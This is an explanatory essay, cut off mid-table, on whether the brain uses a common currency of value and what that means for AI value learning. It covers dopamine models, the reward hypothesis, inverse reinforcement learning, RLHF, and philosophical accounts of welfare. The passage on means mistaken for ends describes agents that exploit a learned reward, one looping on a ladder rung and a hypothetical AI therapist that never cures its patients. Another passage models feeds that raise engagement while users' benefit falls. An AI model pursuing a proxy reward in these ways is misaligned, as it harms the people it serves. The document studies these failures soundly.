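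Sripada replies that this learner does use a common currency, because the reward that adjusts its weights is a single number, whether it comes from food or from safety. Hayden and Niv largely anticipate this reply, since they accept that adding up different rewards requires a common unit. But Sripada's argument supports the claim that one signal trains behaviour, whereas Hayden and Niv mainly deny that the brain compares values when it chooses. A policy learner can be trained by a single signal and still choose without comparing values.

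Sripada also concedes that people who use a shortcut do not compare overall values. He argues that they use value to select the shortcut, and that the brain might settle conflicts between systems in a similar way. Suppose planning assigns a value of 12 to option A and 4 to option B, while a policy learner outputs only a recommendation for B. The brain can't compare 12 with a recommendation, but it could compare the two systems' reliability and speed, as theories of arbitration propose. Wouter Kool's finding that people plan more when planning earns larger rewards fits this proposal. But a scale for comparing systems would not provide one for comparing options such as cake and salad, and Sripada says the overall evidence is not decisive.

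The brain could use a single scale of value even when no such scale describes the person's choices. Suppose an employer likes two job candidates equally, one for her personality and one for her work ethic, and then a third applies who closely resembles the first. People in this position tend to choose the first candidate much less often but the second about as often as before. In the explanation Sripada favours, attention moves between the two qualities, and each candidate gains value when attention is on her strength. If each quality gets half of the employer's attention, the two similar candidates split half of the choices, about 25% each, and the other candidate still gets 50%.

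The employer's brain would be adding up value on one scale throughout. But fixed values for the candidates cannot explain why the first goes from being as popular as the second to being half as popular. Walasek and Brown object that a common currency requires fixed trade-offs between qualities. Their objection is a good one against using one scale to describe people's choices, but weaker against the idea that the brain uses a scale on which values change with attention.

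### What dopamine neurons report

According to the standard theory, dopamine neurons broadcast a single prediction error that trains learning systems throughout the striatum. Early recordings seemed to fit this theory, because most of the neurons responded to unexpected rewards in much the same way.

More recent recordings show that dopamine neurons differ in what they respond to. In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded these neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. During the run, some neurons responded to the mouse's position and others to its movements or to visual cues, but responses to the reward at the end were more uniform.

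Some of this variety may be consistent with a single reward signal. Will Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A learner that corrects its estimate equally fast in both directions settles around 5. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles around 7.5, where the upward and downward corrections balance, and one with the opposite bias settles around 2.5. A reward of 6 then produces a negative error in the learner that expects 7.5 and positive errors in the other two. Together, their estimates also indicate how much the reward varies. Dabney and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice differed in how large a reward had to be to excite rather than inhibit them.

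Rachel Lee and colleagues offered another explanation in 2024, in which each neuron signals the prediction error for one aspect of the animal's situation. Suppose a mouse's position contributes 3 to the value of its situation and a visual cue contributes 2. If a step forward raises the position's contribution to 4 and leaves the cue's unchanged, then, ignoring discounting, one neuron signals an error of 1 and another an error of 0. These errors add up to the single error of the standard theory. The model also explains why the neurons differ less at the reward than during the run, because all of them receive the reward signal.

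Neither model explains every dopamine signal. The action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum do not depend on reward. In 2018 William Menegas and colleagues reported that dopamine there also reinforces avoidance of threats, which might be a further training signal. One reward signal therefore probably does not train all behaviour in mice, but it is still plausible that one drives most learning about rewards.

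### Distances to several goals

Theories of learning usually take the reward signal as given. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that a video game awards points, but nothing in nature tells an animal what an apple is worth. They propose that an animal has several internal goals, or *setpoints*, such as being fed and hydrated, and that reward is progress towards them:

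reward = distance from the setpoints before − distance after

In a simple version, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared needs. If an animal's hunger is 2 and its thirst is 4, the distance is √(4 + 16) = 4.47. Food that lowers hunger by 1 reduces the distance to 4.12, a reward of 0.35. Water that lowers thirst by 1 reduces it to 3.61, a reward of 0.86. The animal should drink, and as its thirst falls, each further drink will be worth less.

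The formula also gives a higher reward for mixtures. If hunger and thirst are both 3, one unit of food and one of water together give a reward of 1.41, while two units of food alone give 1.08.

Juechems and Summerfield think people acquire setpoints for things like wealth, status and moral worth. They cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to stop work once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. In their own experiment, participants ran a virtual zoo and repeatedly chose between offers of lions and elephants. Earnings depended on whichever animal the zoo had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned no more than one with two of each. Participants' choices depended on both how many animals were on offer and which kind they lacked. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, regardless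 of the total number of animals.

The experiment is weak evidence for separate goals because the payment rule rewarded balance, so someone who cared only about money would have behaved similarly. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that both animals in the experiment were ultimately converted into money. They also accept that some behaviour serves pleasure alone, as when animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs.

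The theory is presented as an alternative to a common currency, and it drops the idea that food has a fixed worth, but it still measures value on a single scale. It combines hunger and thirst into one distance, so the animal needs some way of deciding how much hunger is as bad as a given amount of thirst.

### A separate learner for each need

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent does better if it keeps its needs separate while it learns. They simulated agents that moved around a grid to find several resources, each of which met a different need. The needs grew over time, so the agents had to keep collecting each resource.

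One type of agent had a single neural network that learned from one reward combining all the needs. The other had a separate network for each need, which learned only from changes in that need. At every step, this modular agent summed the values its networks gave each action and took the action with the highest total.

The modular agents coped better when the environment changed and when the number of needs increased. They also explored more, without being programmed to. A standard learning agent makes some random moves to discover new options. In a modular agent, a growing need can change which network has the most influence and send the agent somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. Each network's task is also easier, because it can ignore whatever is irrelevant to its need.

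These results show that combining all needs into one reward can make learning harder, even when the agent's overall aim is the same. But they come from simulated grids and one family of learning algorithms, and a single-reward agent with a better method of exploration might do as well. The modular agents also relied on a common scale to choose actions, so if the thirst network's values were ten times too large, thirst would nearly always determine the choice.

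### When one reward is enough

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that some agents need a separate reward for each objective.

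Silver and colleagues suggested that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but a weighted combination can rule out compromises that many people would choose. Suppose one plan scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always gets 4, and one of the others always gets at least 5. A weighted sum therefore never selects the third plan. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would select it, so the example is evidence against using fixed weights, not against using a single reward.

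Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward can express it if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
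| Completeness | Any two prospects are comparable, even if they are equally good | Pursuing justice and mercy with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, at the same odds, keeps their order | Keeping an average below a limit |
| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of a death, however small, for the sake of money |
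| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting variety |

Goals with a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a dieter wants to enjoy her meals as much as possible while averaging no more than 600 calories each. Soup has 600 calories and gives her 4 units of enjoyment, cake has 1,000 calories and gives her 10, and a cracker has 200 and gives her none. She prefers soup to cake, because cake would break the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets her choice or the cracker. The gamble with soup averages 400 calories and 2 units of enjoyment. The gamble with cake averages 600 calories and 5 units, so she now prefers it.

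No single reward can produce both preferences. If soup has a higher expected reward than cake, then a gamble between soup and the cracker has a higher expected reward than a gamble between cake and the cracker at the same odds. Subtracting a penalty for calories doesn't help. Soup beats cake only if the penalty is more than 1.5 units per 100 calories, and at that level the soup gamble also beats the cake gamble. Bowling and colleagues conclude that problems with such limits don't always count as goals under their definition. One could equally conclude that the definition leaves out some reasonable goals.

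The first four conditions guarantee that one number can represent the worth of each whole history. The reward for an event could then be the amount it raises that number, but calculating this might require remembering everything that happened before. The fifth condition allows the reward to depend only on the latest event. Suppose the dieter likes soup and salad equally for dinner but prefers salad if she had soup for lunch. Her preference between dinners starts at zero, and multiplying zero by any factor cannot produce a preference for salad. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent may take either of two actions in one place as long as it takes the other elsewhere. This problem is easier to fix, because the reward can depend on a record of what she had for lunch. Similarly, in the zoo experiment, the reward for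 another lion depends on how many animals of each kind the zoo already has.

Bowling and colleagues argue that human inconsistency does not refute the reward hypothesis, because people can pursue a consistent goal badly. Incomparable goals are a more serious difficulty, since, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, accepting the hypothesis means excluding them. A person who can't decide between careers in law and music may remain just as undecided when the law career offers an extra £100 a year. No pair of numbers fits this pattern, because if she had valued the two careers equally at first, the extra money would make law better. A reward function that ranked the careers would give her a preference she doesn't have.

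## Learning a person's values from mixed behaviour

In *value learning*, an AI system tries to infer what people value from their behaviour, judgments or other evidence. Most methods represent those values as a single reward function. When a person's habits, cravings and plans conflict, such a function may predict her behaviour but misdescribe what she wants.

### From choices to a reward function

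*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain a record of someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of scrambling an egg, which people can easily demonstrate but is hard to specify as a reward function. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

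The inference needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward. The usual assumption is that people choose the better option more often, but not always:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward of each option and β is the person's choice sensitivity. She chooses at random if β is 0, and almost always takes the option with the higher reward if β is very large. An observer can use the rule to infer how strongly she prefers one option from how often she chooses it. For example, if β is 1 and she picks A over B 73% of the time, then A's reward is 1 higher than B's for her. When options lead to further choices, the rule uses their total values instead of their immediate rewards.

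A related method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses people's judgments to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, often by the same formula. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. In the textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert says that a reward model at best compresses many kinds of desire into one number. The model also treats each comparison as independent, although people's preferences can shift as they judge one example after another. But Lambert notes that developers mostly use RLHF to improve performance on particular skills, so they need not treat the reward model as an account of what anyone values.

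### A habit that looks like a preference

These methods assume that a person's choices follow one set of values, apart from random error. Critics point out that several systems contribute to people's choices and sometimes value the same option differently. A person's choices may then differ systematically from what she wants, and an observer who assumes only random error will mistake the pattern for a preference. The reward that best fits her behaviour will blend the systems' values, and an AI that maximises it may give her things she doesn't want.

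Suppose the dieter at the buffet now prefers salad to lasagne by 1. Her planning system values lasagne at 0 and salad at 1, while her habit system has cached values of 1 for lasagne and 0 for salad. If habit has a weight of 0.8 and planning 0.2, the combined values are

lasagne: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

salad: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

With a choice sensitivity of 5, she takes the lasagne 95% of the time. An observer who knows her sensitivity infers that lasagne is better for her, with a reward 0.6 higher. Watching another thousand meals would only make the observer more confident. The inferred reward predicts her next meal very well, but an assistant using it to order her lunch would order the lasagne.

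The example is consistent with the reward hypothesis, because one reward function could describe what she does and another could describe what she wants. The observer's mistake is to infer the function that describes her behaviour and treat it as the one that describes what she wants.

The observer gets the order wrong only if habit outweighs planning. With a habit weight of 0.25, the observer would correctly infer that she prefers salad, but by 0.5 instead of 1. In the original study of the two-step task, model-free values had more weight than planning, but they had less in a study that explained the rules with a story. It is also doubtful that these weights measure habit. In most devaluation experiments, people with time to think cut back on actions whose outcomes they no longer wanted. The argument is therefore stronger for hurried choices than for considered ones.

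It is probably also weaker for RLHF than for records of daily life. Someone comparing two poems about a goldfish has no habit of choosing either. Her answer may still depend on how the question is asked, as preference reversals show.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Watching the dieter somewhere new might suggest to the observer that she has a habit, but it wouldn't prove it. In an unfamiliar restaurant, where planning alone determined her choice, she would take the lasagne less than 1% of the time. This fits with her wanting salad but having a lasagne habit at the buffet, and equally well with her liking lasagne at the buffet and salad elsewhere.

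Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all. If the dieter always took lasagne, her behaviour would fit each of these descriptions:

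| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Lasagne | She takes what she wants most |
| To avoid lasagne | She takes what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She takes lasagne regardless of what she wants |
| Salad | She plans sensibly, but habit prevails at the buffet |

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any adequate description has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The first three descriptions in the table add almost nothing to that program. The first, for instance, just assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. These three are therefore about as simple as any adequate description can be, so choosing the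 simplest won't rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by evidence such as disagreements between people and cultures about what counts as rational. But the problem would remain even if the sensible account were the simplest. Reversing both its reward function and its planner would give an account in which she wants the exact opposite and reliably fails to get it. This reversed account produces the same behaviour and takes only a few more instructions to write down.

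Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless, because adding 10 to every reward or doubling them all doesn't change which option is best. Observers can reduce other kinds of uncertainty by watching someone who chooses perfectly in many different environments. Confusing values with errors is a worse problem, because it remains even under Armstrong and Mindermann's assumption that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

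Yet people routinely judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these did not come from observation alone. An AI system would need such assumptions too. Researchers who test for habits in people already rely on them. To check whether a participant still wants a snack, they usually ask how pleasant she finds it. Her answer is also behaviour, so it helps only if people usually mean what they say. That assumption is modest, and the result gives no reason to reject it, but it does mean that more data can't replace the assumption.

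### Building in a model of the mistakes

One remedy is to give the program that infers a person's values a model of the mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that assumes only random error could predict her smoking well without identifying what she values. Their program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given a person's actions. The biases include impatience, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is.

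Suppose Alice values a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut shop at 6, with k at 1. She starts five steps from the café and three from the shop, which is on the way. From there, the café is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the shop 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the shop door, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 3.3, so she goes in. In the program's terms, Alice is *naive* because she didn't foresee her change of mind. A *sophisticated* agent would foresee it and might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

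In one test, an agent ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a version without impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it, so the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's. But 0.59 is not much above even odds. The agents were also invented, so agreement between the program and human judges can't show that either would be right about a real person.

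The program also has to assume the right bias, and it doesn't include habits. An observer who knew the dieter's cached values and that habit had a weight of 0.8 could recover her preference exactly. If d is how much she prefers salad, then 0.6 = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × d, so d = 1. But an observer who assumed that habit had a weight of 0.5 would get d = −0.2, a slight preference for lasagne. Any assumed weight below 0.6 would make her seem to prefer lasagne. Human experiments have produced conflicting results about how much habit matters, so an observer could easily get the weight wrong by this much.

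### People who are still finding out

People may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who watches films from several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. They ask what an observer could learn about her preferences under two assumptions about how she learns.

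In one case, she is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her favourite is whatever she chose last. But the observer may learn nothing about the other genres from her choices. If she watches a thriller every night, she might like all genres equally or dislike everything except thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably tell such cases apart, so a recommender would have no sound basis for choosing another genre if the thrillers ran out.

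In the other case, she keeps choosing with some randomness, by the usual formula, while her reward estimates approach the true values. Her less frequent choices are then informative. If β is 1 and she chooses thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%, she values thrillers about 1.25 more than comedies (log(70/20)) and comedies about 0.69 more than documentaries (log(20/10)). For this kind of learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove upper bounds on the observer's error that depend on how fast she learns and how often she tries each option.

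The useful result comes from people who keep making choices they consider worse, and it requires that their choices eventually reflect what they want. The dieter fits neither case, because she will keep taking lasagne as long as her habit lasts, however well she knows that she prefers salad. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

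### Reasons as well as choices

Many things that people value never show up in their choices. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not having a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had to act on this preference, but anyone can infer it from their wish not to get hurt. He proposes that AI systems should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour.

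This requires a record of why a person values something. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination. If avoiding flu is worth 10 to her and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 30% to 10%, vaccination is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, although it brings no reward in itself. An observer who records only that she values vaccination cannot infer that she would also value other protection against flu, or that she would stop wanting the vaccine if flu disappeared.

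The same reasoning might help with the dieter. If the observer knows that she cares about her health and believes salad is healthier, her always choosing lasagne is evidence of a habit, though weak evidence, because she might care more about taste. The proposal also assumes that people's values mostly fit together as means and ends. De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports a common currency of value in the brain, but the evidence is more disputed than this suggests.

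Another approach learns several rewards instead of one. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues first estimate how well each action serves each of several named values, and then how much weight a particular person gives to each value. They tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes on a road network based on Shanghai's. Separating the values makes the result easier to inspect, but combining them in a weighted sum can rule out reasonable compromises. The method also does not separate the systems that produce a person's behaviour, so a strong habit could still distort the estimated weights.

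### Means mistaken for ends

An observer who concludes that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding has mistaken a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this error can lead to the worst possible result, even when the steps an AI system rewards are useful.

Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward, M. At each step in the common state or the means, the agent can stay or try to move on. From the common state, it reaches the means only occasionally. Moving on from the means takes it straight to the end, and it then returns to the common state.

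Suppose M is 13 and the agent needs ten steps on average to leave the common state. It does best by always trying to move on. A full round then takes 12 steps on average and earns −1 + 13 = 12, or 1 per step.

Now suppose the agent's designers train it on the value of each state instead of its reward. Value here is the reward that the agent can expect before it returns to the common state, minus the average of 1 for each step:

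| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | (−1 − 1) + (13 − 1) = 10 |
| End | 13 | 13 − 1 = 12 |

An agent that treats these values as rewards gets 10 at every step if it stays at the means. If it went round instead, it would get only 10 + 12 = 22 in 12 steps, or about 1.8 per step. It therefore stays at the means forever and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the lowest possible average.

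A partial mistake can be enough to keep the agent at the means. If the learned reward is 80% true reward and 20% value, staying there brings 1.2 per step and going round brings about 1.17. A smaller mistake is enough when the end is rarer and more valuable. If leaving the common state takes 1,000 steps and the end is worth 1,003, the agent stays even if value makes up only about 0.2% of the learned reward.

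Standard methods could well produce this mistake. They often learn from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour, and assume that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. But someone may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues consider the case where people judge clips by the rewards in them plus the value of the final state. They prove that if each clip shows a single step from the same starting point, then with enough data the learned reward is the value function, apart from a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

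Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. To finish the level, the agent has to climb a ladder and then reach a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung instead of going on. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it learned from transcripts of good therapy, it might come to treat each short success in resisting a compulsion as rewarding. A cured patient would provide no more such successes, so the AI might never help anyone to resist for longer.

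They prove theorems about the severe failure only for the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble where the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat but unpleasant or costly. The danger is smaller when people would be happy to repeat the means.

This mistake can occur even when a person has only one motivational system, as in the proof, where people know exactly what each state is worth and have no habits. Having several systems makes the mistake harder to correct, because a cached value doesn't indicate whether a state is good in itself or because of what usually follows it. For example, someone who has saved money for years may have come to want savings for their own sake, in which case an observer would be wrong to treat saving as only a means.

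### Engagement that rises as benefit falls

Online platforms face these problems on a large scale because they learn what users want mainly from their clicks and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a platform could make its users worse off even if it only wanted to benefit them, so disappointing feeds need not come from a conflict between profit and users' interests. They compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

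In their model, each user has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. System 2 decides whether to open the app. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Each of these is worth v to it, while the time spent on any item costs W. There is also a probability p that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. The averages are

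items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The last term in each formula covers the items that the user views after system 2 has had enough. If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away. With v at 1.5 and W at 1, the model gives:

| Content | Items system 2 wants | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer, p = 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
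| More moreish, p = 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish, p = 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the platform's data, sessions grow from 10 items to 14 in both the second and third rows, but users are better off in one row and much worse off in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, engagement rises until users abruptly quit.

Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because it may also be better. Suppose that v rises from 1.5 to 1.7 when p reaches 0.5, and to 1.82 when p reaches 0.8. The net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 and falls to 4.2, while the session keeps getting longer. A platform that tracked only session length would pass the point of greatest net benefit without noticing.

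Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. This fits their model, but it also fits a simpler account in which users misjudge how much they enjoy the content. The model's system 1 is closer to craving than to habit, since it reacts to each item and learns nothing from repetition. The model also assumes that only system 2's benefit counts as the user's own, a philosophical claim that behaviour could not establish.

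If the model is roughly right, a platform could learn more from whether people choose to come back than from how long they stay, because system 2 alone decides whether to open the app. But real users may also open an app out of habit, and their visits would then mislead the platform as their long sessions do.

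## Which of a person's evaluations should count as their values

A man has smoked for twenty years. He lights up after dinner without thinking, and seeing another smoker makes him crave a cigarette, but he stopped enjoying them long ago. Last month he resolved to quit. A friend who does his shopping knows all of this, including exactly how strongly each system moves him, and must decide whether to buy him cigarettes.

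The friend has to decide which of his motives should guide her, and better measurements of their strength would only help her predict what he will do. Suppose craving and habit move him towards smoking with strengths of 6 and 3, while his resolution pulls the other way with a strength of 7. The total is 2 in favour of smoking, so he will probably smoke. To decide what she should do, she could go by what he endorses on reflection, by how his life feels to him, or by what he would choose if he made no mistakes. All three standards favour leaving the cigarettes in the shop, though for different reasons, and they disagree in slightly different cases.

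### Endorsing a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people, unlike other animals, care which of their desires they act on. A smoker may have both a desire to smoke and a desire not to. If he wants the desire not to smoke to be the one that moves him, he has what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*. Wanting to have a desire is not enough to count as one. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug.

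The smoker resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that this addict can say the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a *wanton* addict, who has the same conflicting desires but no preference between them, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. If the smoker were a wanton, his friend would have no endorsement to follow.

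In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is just one more desire, and so has no special authority over the others. A smoker who wants his desire to quit to prevail might also wish he cared less about quitting, and nothing in the hierarchy of desires determines which level should prevail. Frankfurt thought a person could end the regress by identifying decisively with one desire, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there.

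Watson distinguished instead between desiring something and valuing it, or judging it to be good. "What a person most wants" can mean either his strongest desire or what he values most. Sometimes a person sees no value in what he desires. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without giving the injury even a small positive value for other considerations to outweigh. More often, a person sees some value in what he desires, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest.

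Whether the smoker sees any good in smoking affects what reason his friend has to help him. Watson contrasts a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil with a celibate who thinks that sex is good but abstinence is better. Only the celibate believes he is giving up something good. If the smoker thought that a cigarette with old friends was worth something, his friend might have a reason to buy him one for a reunion. If he sees nothing good in smoking, she still has a reason to help because his craving is unpleasant. But Watson points out that this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and satisfying it is only one way to do that. For the smoker, nicotine patches might work just as well as a cigarette.

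Valuing is also different from model-based evaluation. Watson describes a view he associates with David Hume, in which reason works out how to satisfy desires but does not judge them. Model-based evaluation similarly takes the worth of each outcome as given. The smoker's planning system could just as easily work out which shops sell cigarettes at midnight. Watson prefers Plato's view that reason also judges what is worth having. If Watson is right, we could not learn what the smoker values even from a perfect record of his planning, because some of his plans serve the craving.

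### When reflection goes wrong

Following someone's considered judgement is a good rule only if that judgement is better than the impulses it overrules. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* to argue that it may be worse. Huck, a boy in the American South, is helping an enslaved man called Jim to escape. He comes to believe that this is stealing from Jim's owner and decides to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't bring himself to do it. He lies to protect Jim and afterwards thinks he was weak.

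Arpaly argues that Huck did the right thing for a good reason. Travelling with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a fellow human being, although he has never put this into words and it isn't part of his moral beliefs. A friend who acted on what Huck endorsed would have handed Jim over.

A defender of reflection could reply that Huck would have endorsed protecting Jim if he had known more and thought longer. But the friend would then be following a judgement Huck never made, and she would need her own view of what counts as thinking well. The defender could also reply that the example concerns whether Huck deserves moral credit, not what is good for him. This is fair, but reflection can also go wrong about a person's own good; someone with anorexia, for example, may firmly endorse eating far too little.

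The smoker's craving is quite different from Huck's sympathy for Jim. The craving responds to the sight of a cigarette and to how long he has gone without one, and neither is a reason to smoke that he has overlooked. If he had instead resolved never to speak to his brother again, but kept finding himself outside his brother's house, his friend should be much less confident that the resolution was right.

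### How his life feels

Hedonists hold that a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. On this view, a smoker's craving counts only as an unpleasant feeling, and his resolution to quit counts only if keeping it would make his life more pleasant. Cigarettes no longer give him much pleasure beyond relief from the craving, so he would probably lose little by quitting. But if withdrawal lowered his well-being by 10 units a day for 30 days, and quitting raised it by 1 unit a day after that, he would need 300 of those better days to make up for the loss. If he had only six months to live, a hedonist would tell him to keep smoking, even if he still wanted to quit.

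Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, a thought experiment from 1974, is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give a person any experiences he liked, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while he floated in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain. He would believe it was all really happening. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. Nozick concluded that people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing and being so. If the smoker would refuse, a hedonist friend would have to think he was making a mistake.

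Some of this reluctance may come from attachment to the life people already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had always been in such a machine, and roughly half chose to stay in it. That weakens Nozick's argument, but the other half still wanted to leave for a reality they knew almost nothing about. Their answer is hard to explain if only pleasure matters to them. Pleasure could still be one of several things that make a life good, and in the smoker's case its absence is a good reason to doubt that smoking benefits him.

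### Choices without the mistakes

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted a standard of welfare based on people's own choices rather than an outsider's theory of what is good for them. In 2009 they proposed that one option is clearly better for someone than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. The smoker throws away a packet at eight in the morning and buys another at ten at night, so by this test neither smoking nor abstaining is clearly better for him.

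Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to set aside some choices, provided evidence other than the choices shows that the person's decision process malfunctioned. If brain research confirmed that cues put the smoker into a hot state at night, as in their model of addiction, his friend could disregard the evening purchases. The smoker's remaining choices would favour abstaining.

It is hard to say what counts as a malfunction without already knowing what is good for the smoker. The smell of bread also excites the brain and makes people buy things, but few would call buying a loaf a malfunction. One could even argue that the smoker's morning choice is the mistaken one. Loewenstein's evidence suggests that people give too little weight to states they are not in, so in the morning he may underestimate how miserable he will be in the evening. Research on his brain could show that he chooses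 differently in the two states, but we would need some other standard to judge in which state he chooses better.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more general objection in 2016. They argued that removing people's errors makes sense only if there is a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that the errors conceal. Psychology gives little reason to expect one. For example, a preference reversal may not conceal any true preference.

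Some mistakes are easier to identify. If the smoker bought ordinary cigarettes because someone had put them in a box marked "nicotine-free", he would agree at once that he had not meant to buy them. Asking people whether they meant to choose what they chose works well when they had a false belief about what the option was. It works much less well for the smoker's actual problem, because he knows what he is buying.

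### Human reward as a target for AI

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf faces the same choice as the friend. DeepMind (2020), introducing a paper on the subject, notes that technical work alone cannot settle which values to give such a system. Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, lists several ways in which people treat things as valuable, any of which a system could learn. The smoker illustrates how much they can differ:

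| Kind of valuing | In the smoker |
|---|---|
| Choices and dispositions to choose | Buying cigarettes at night |
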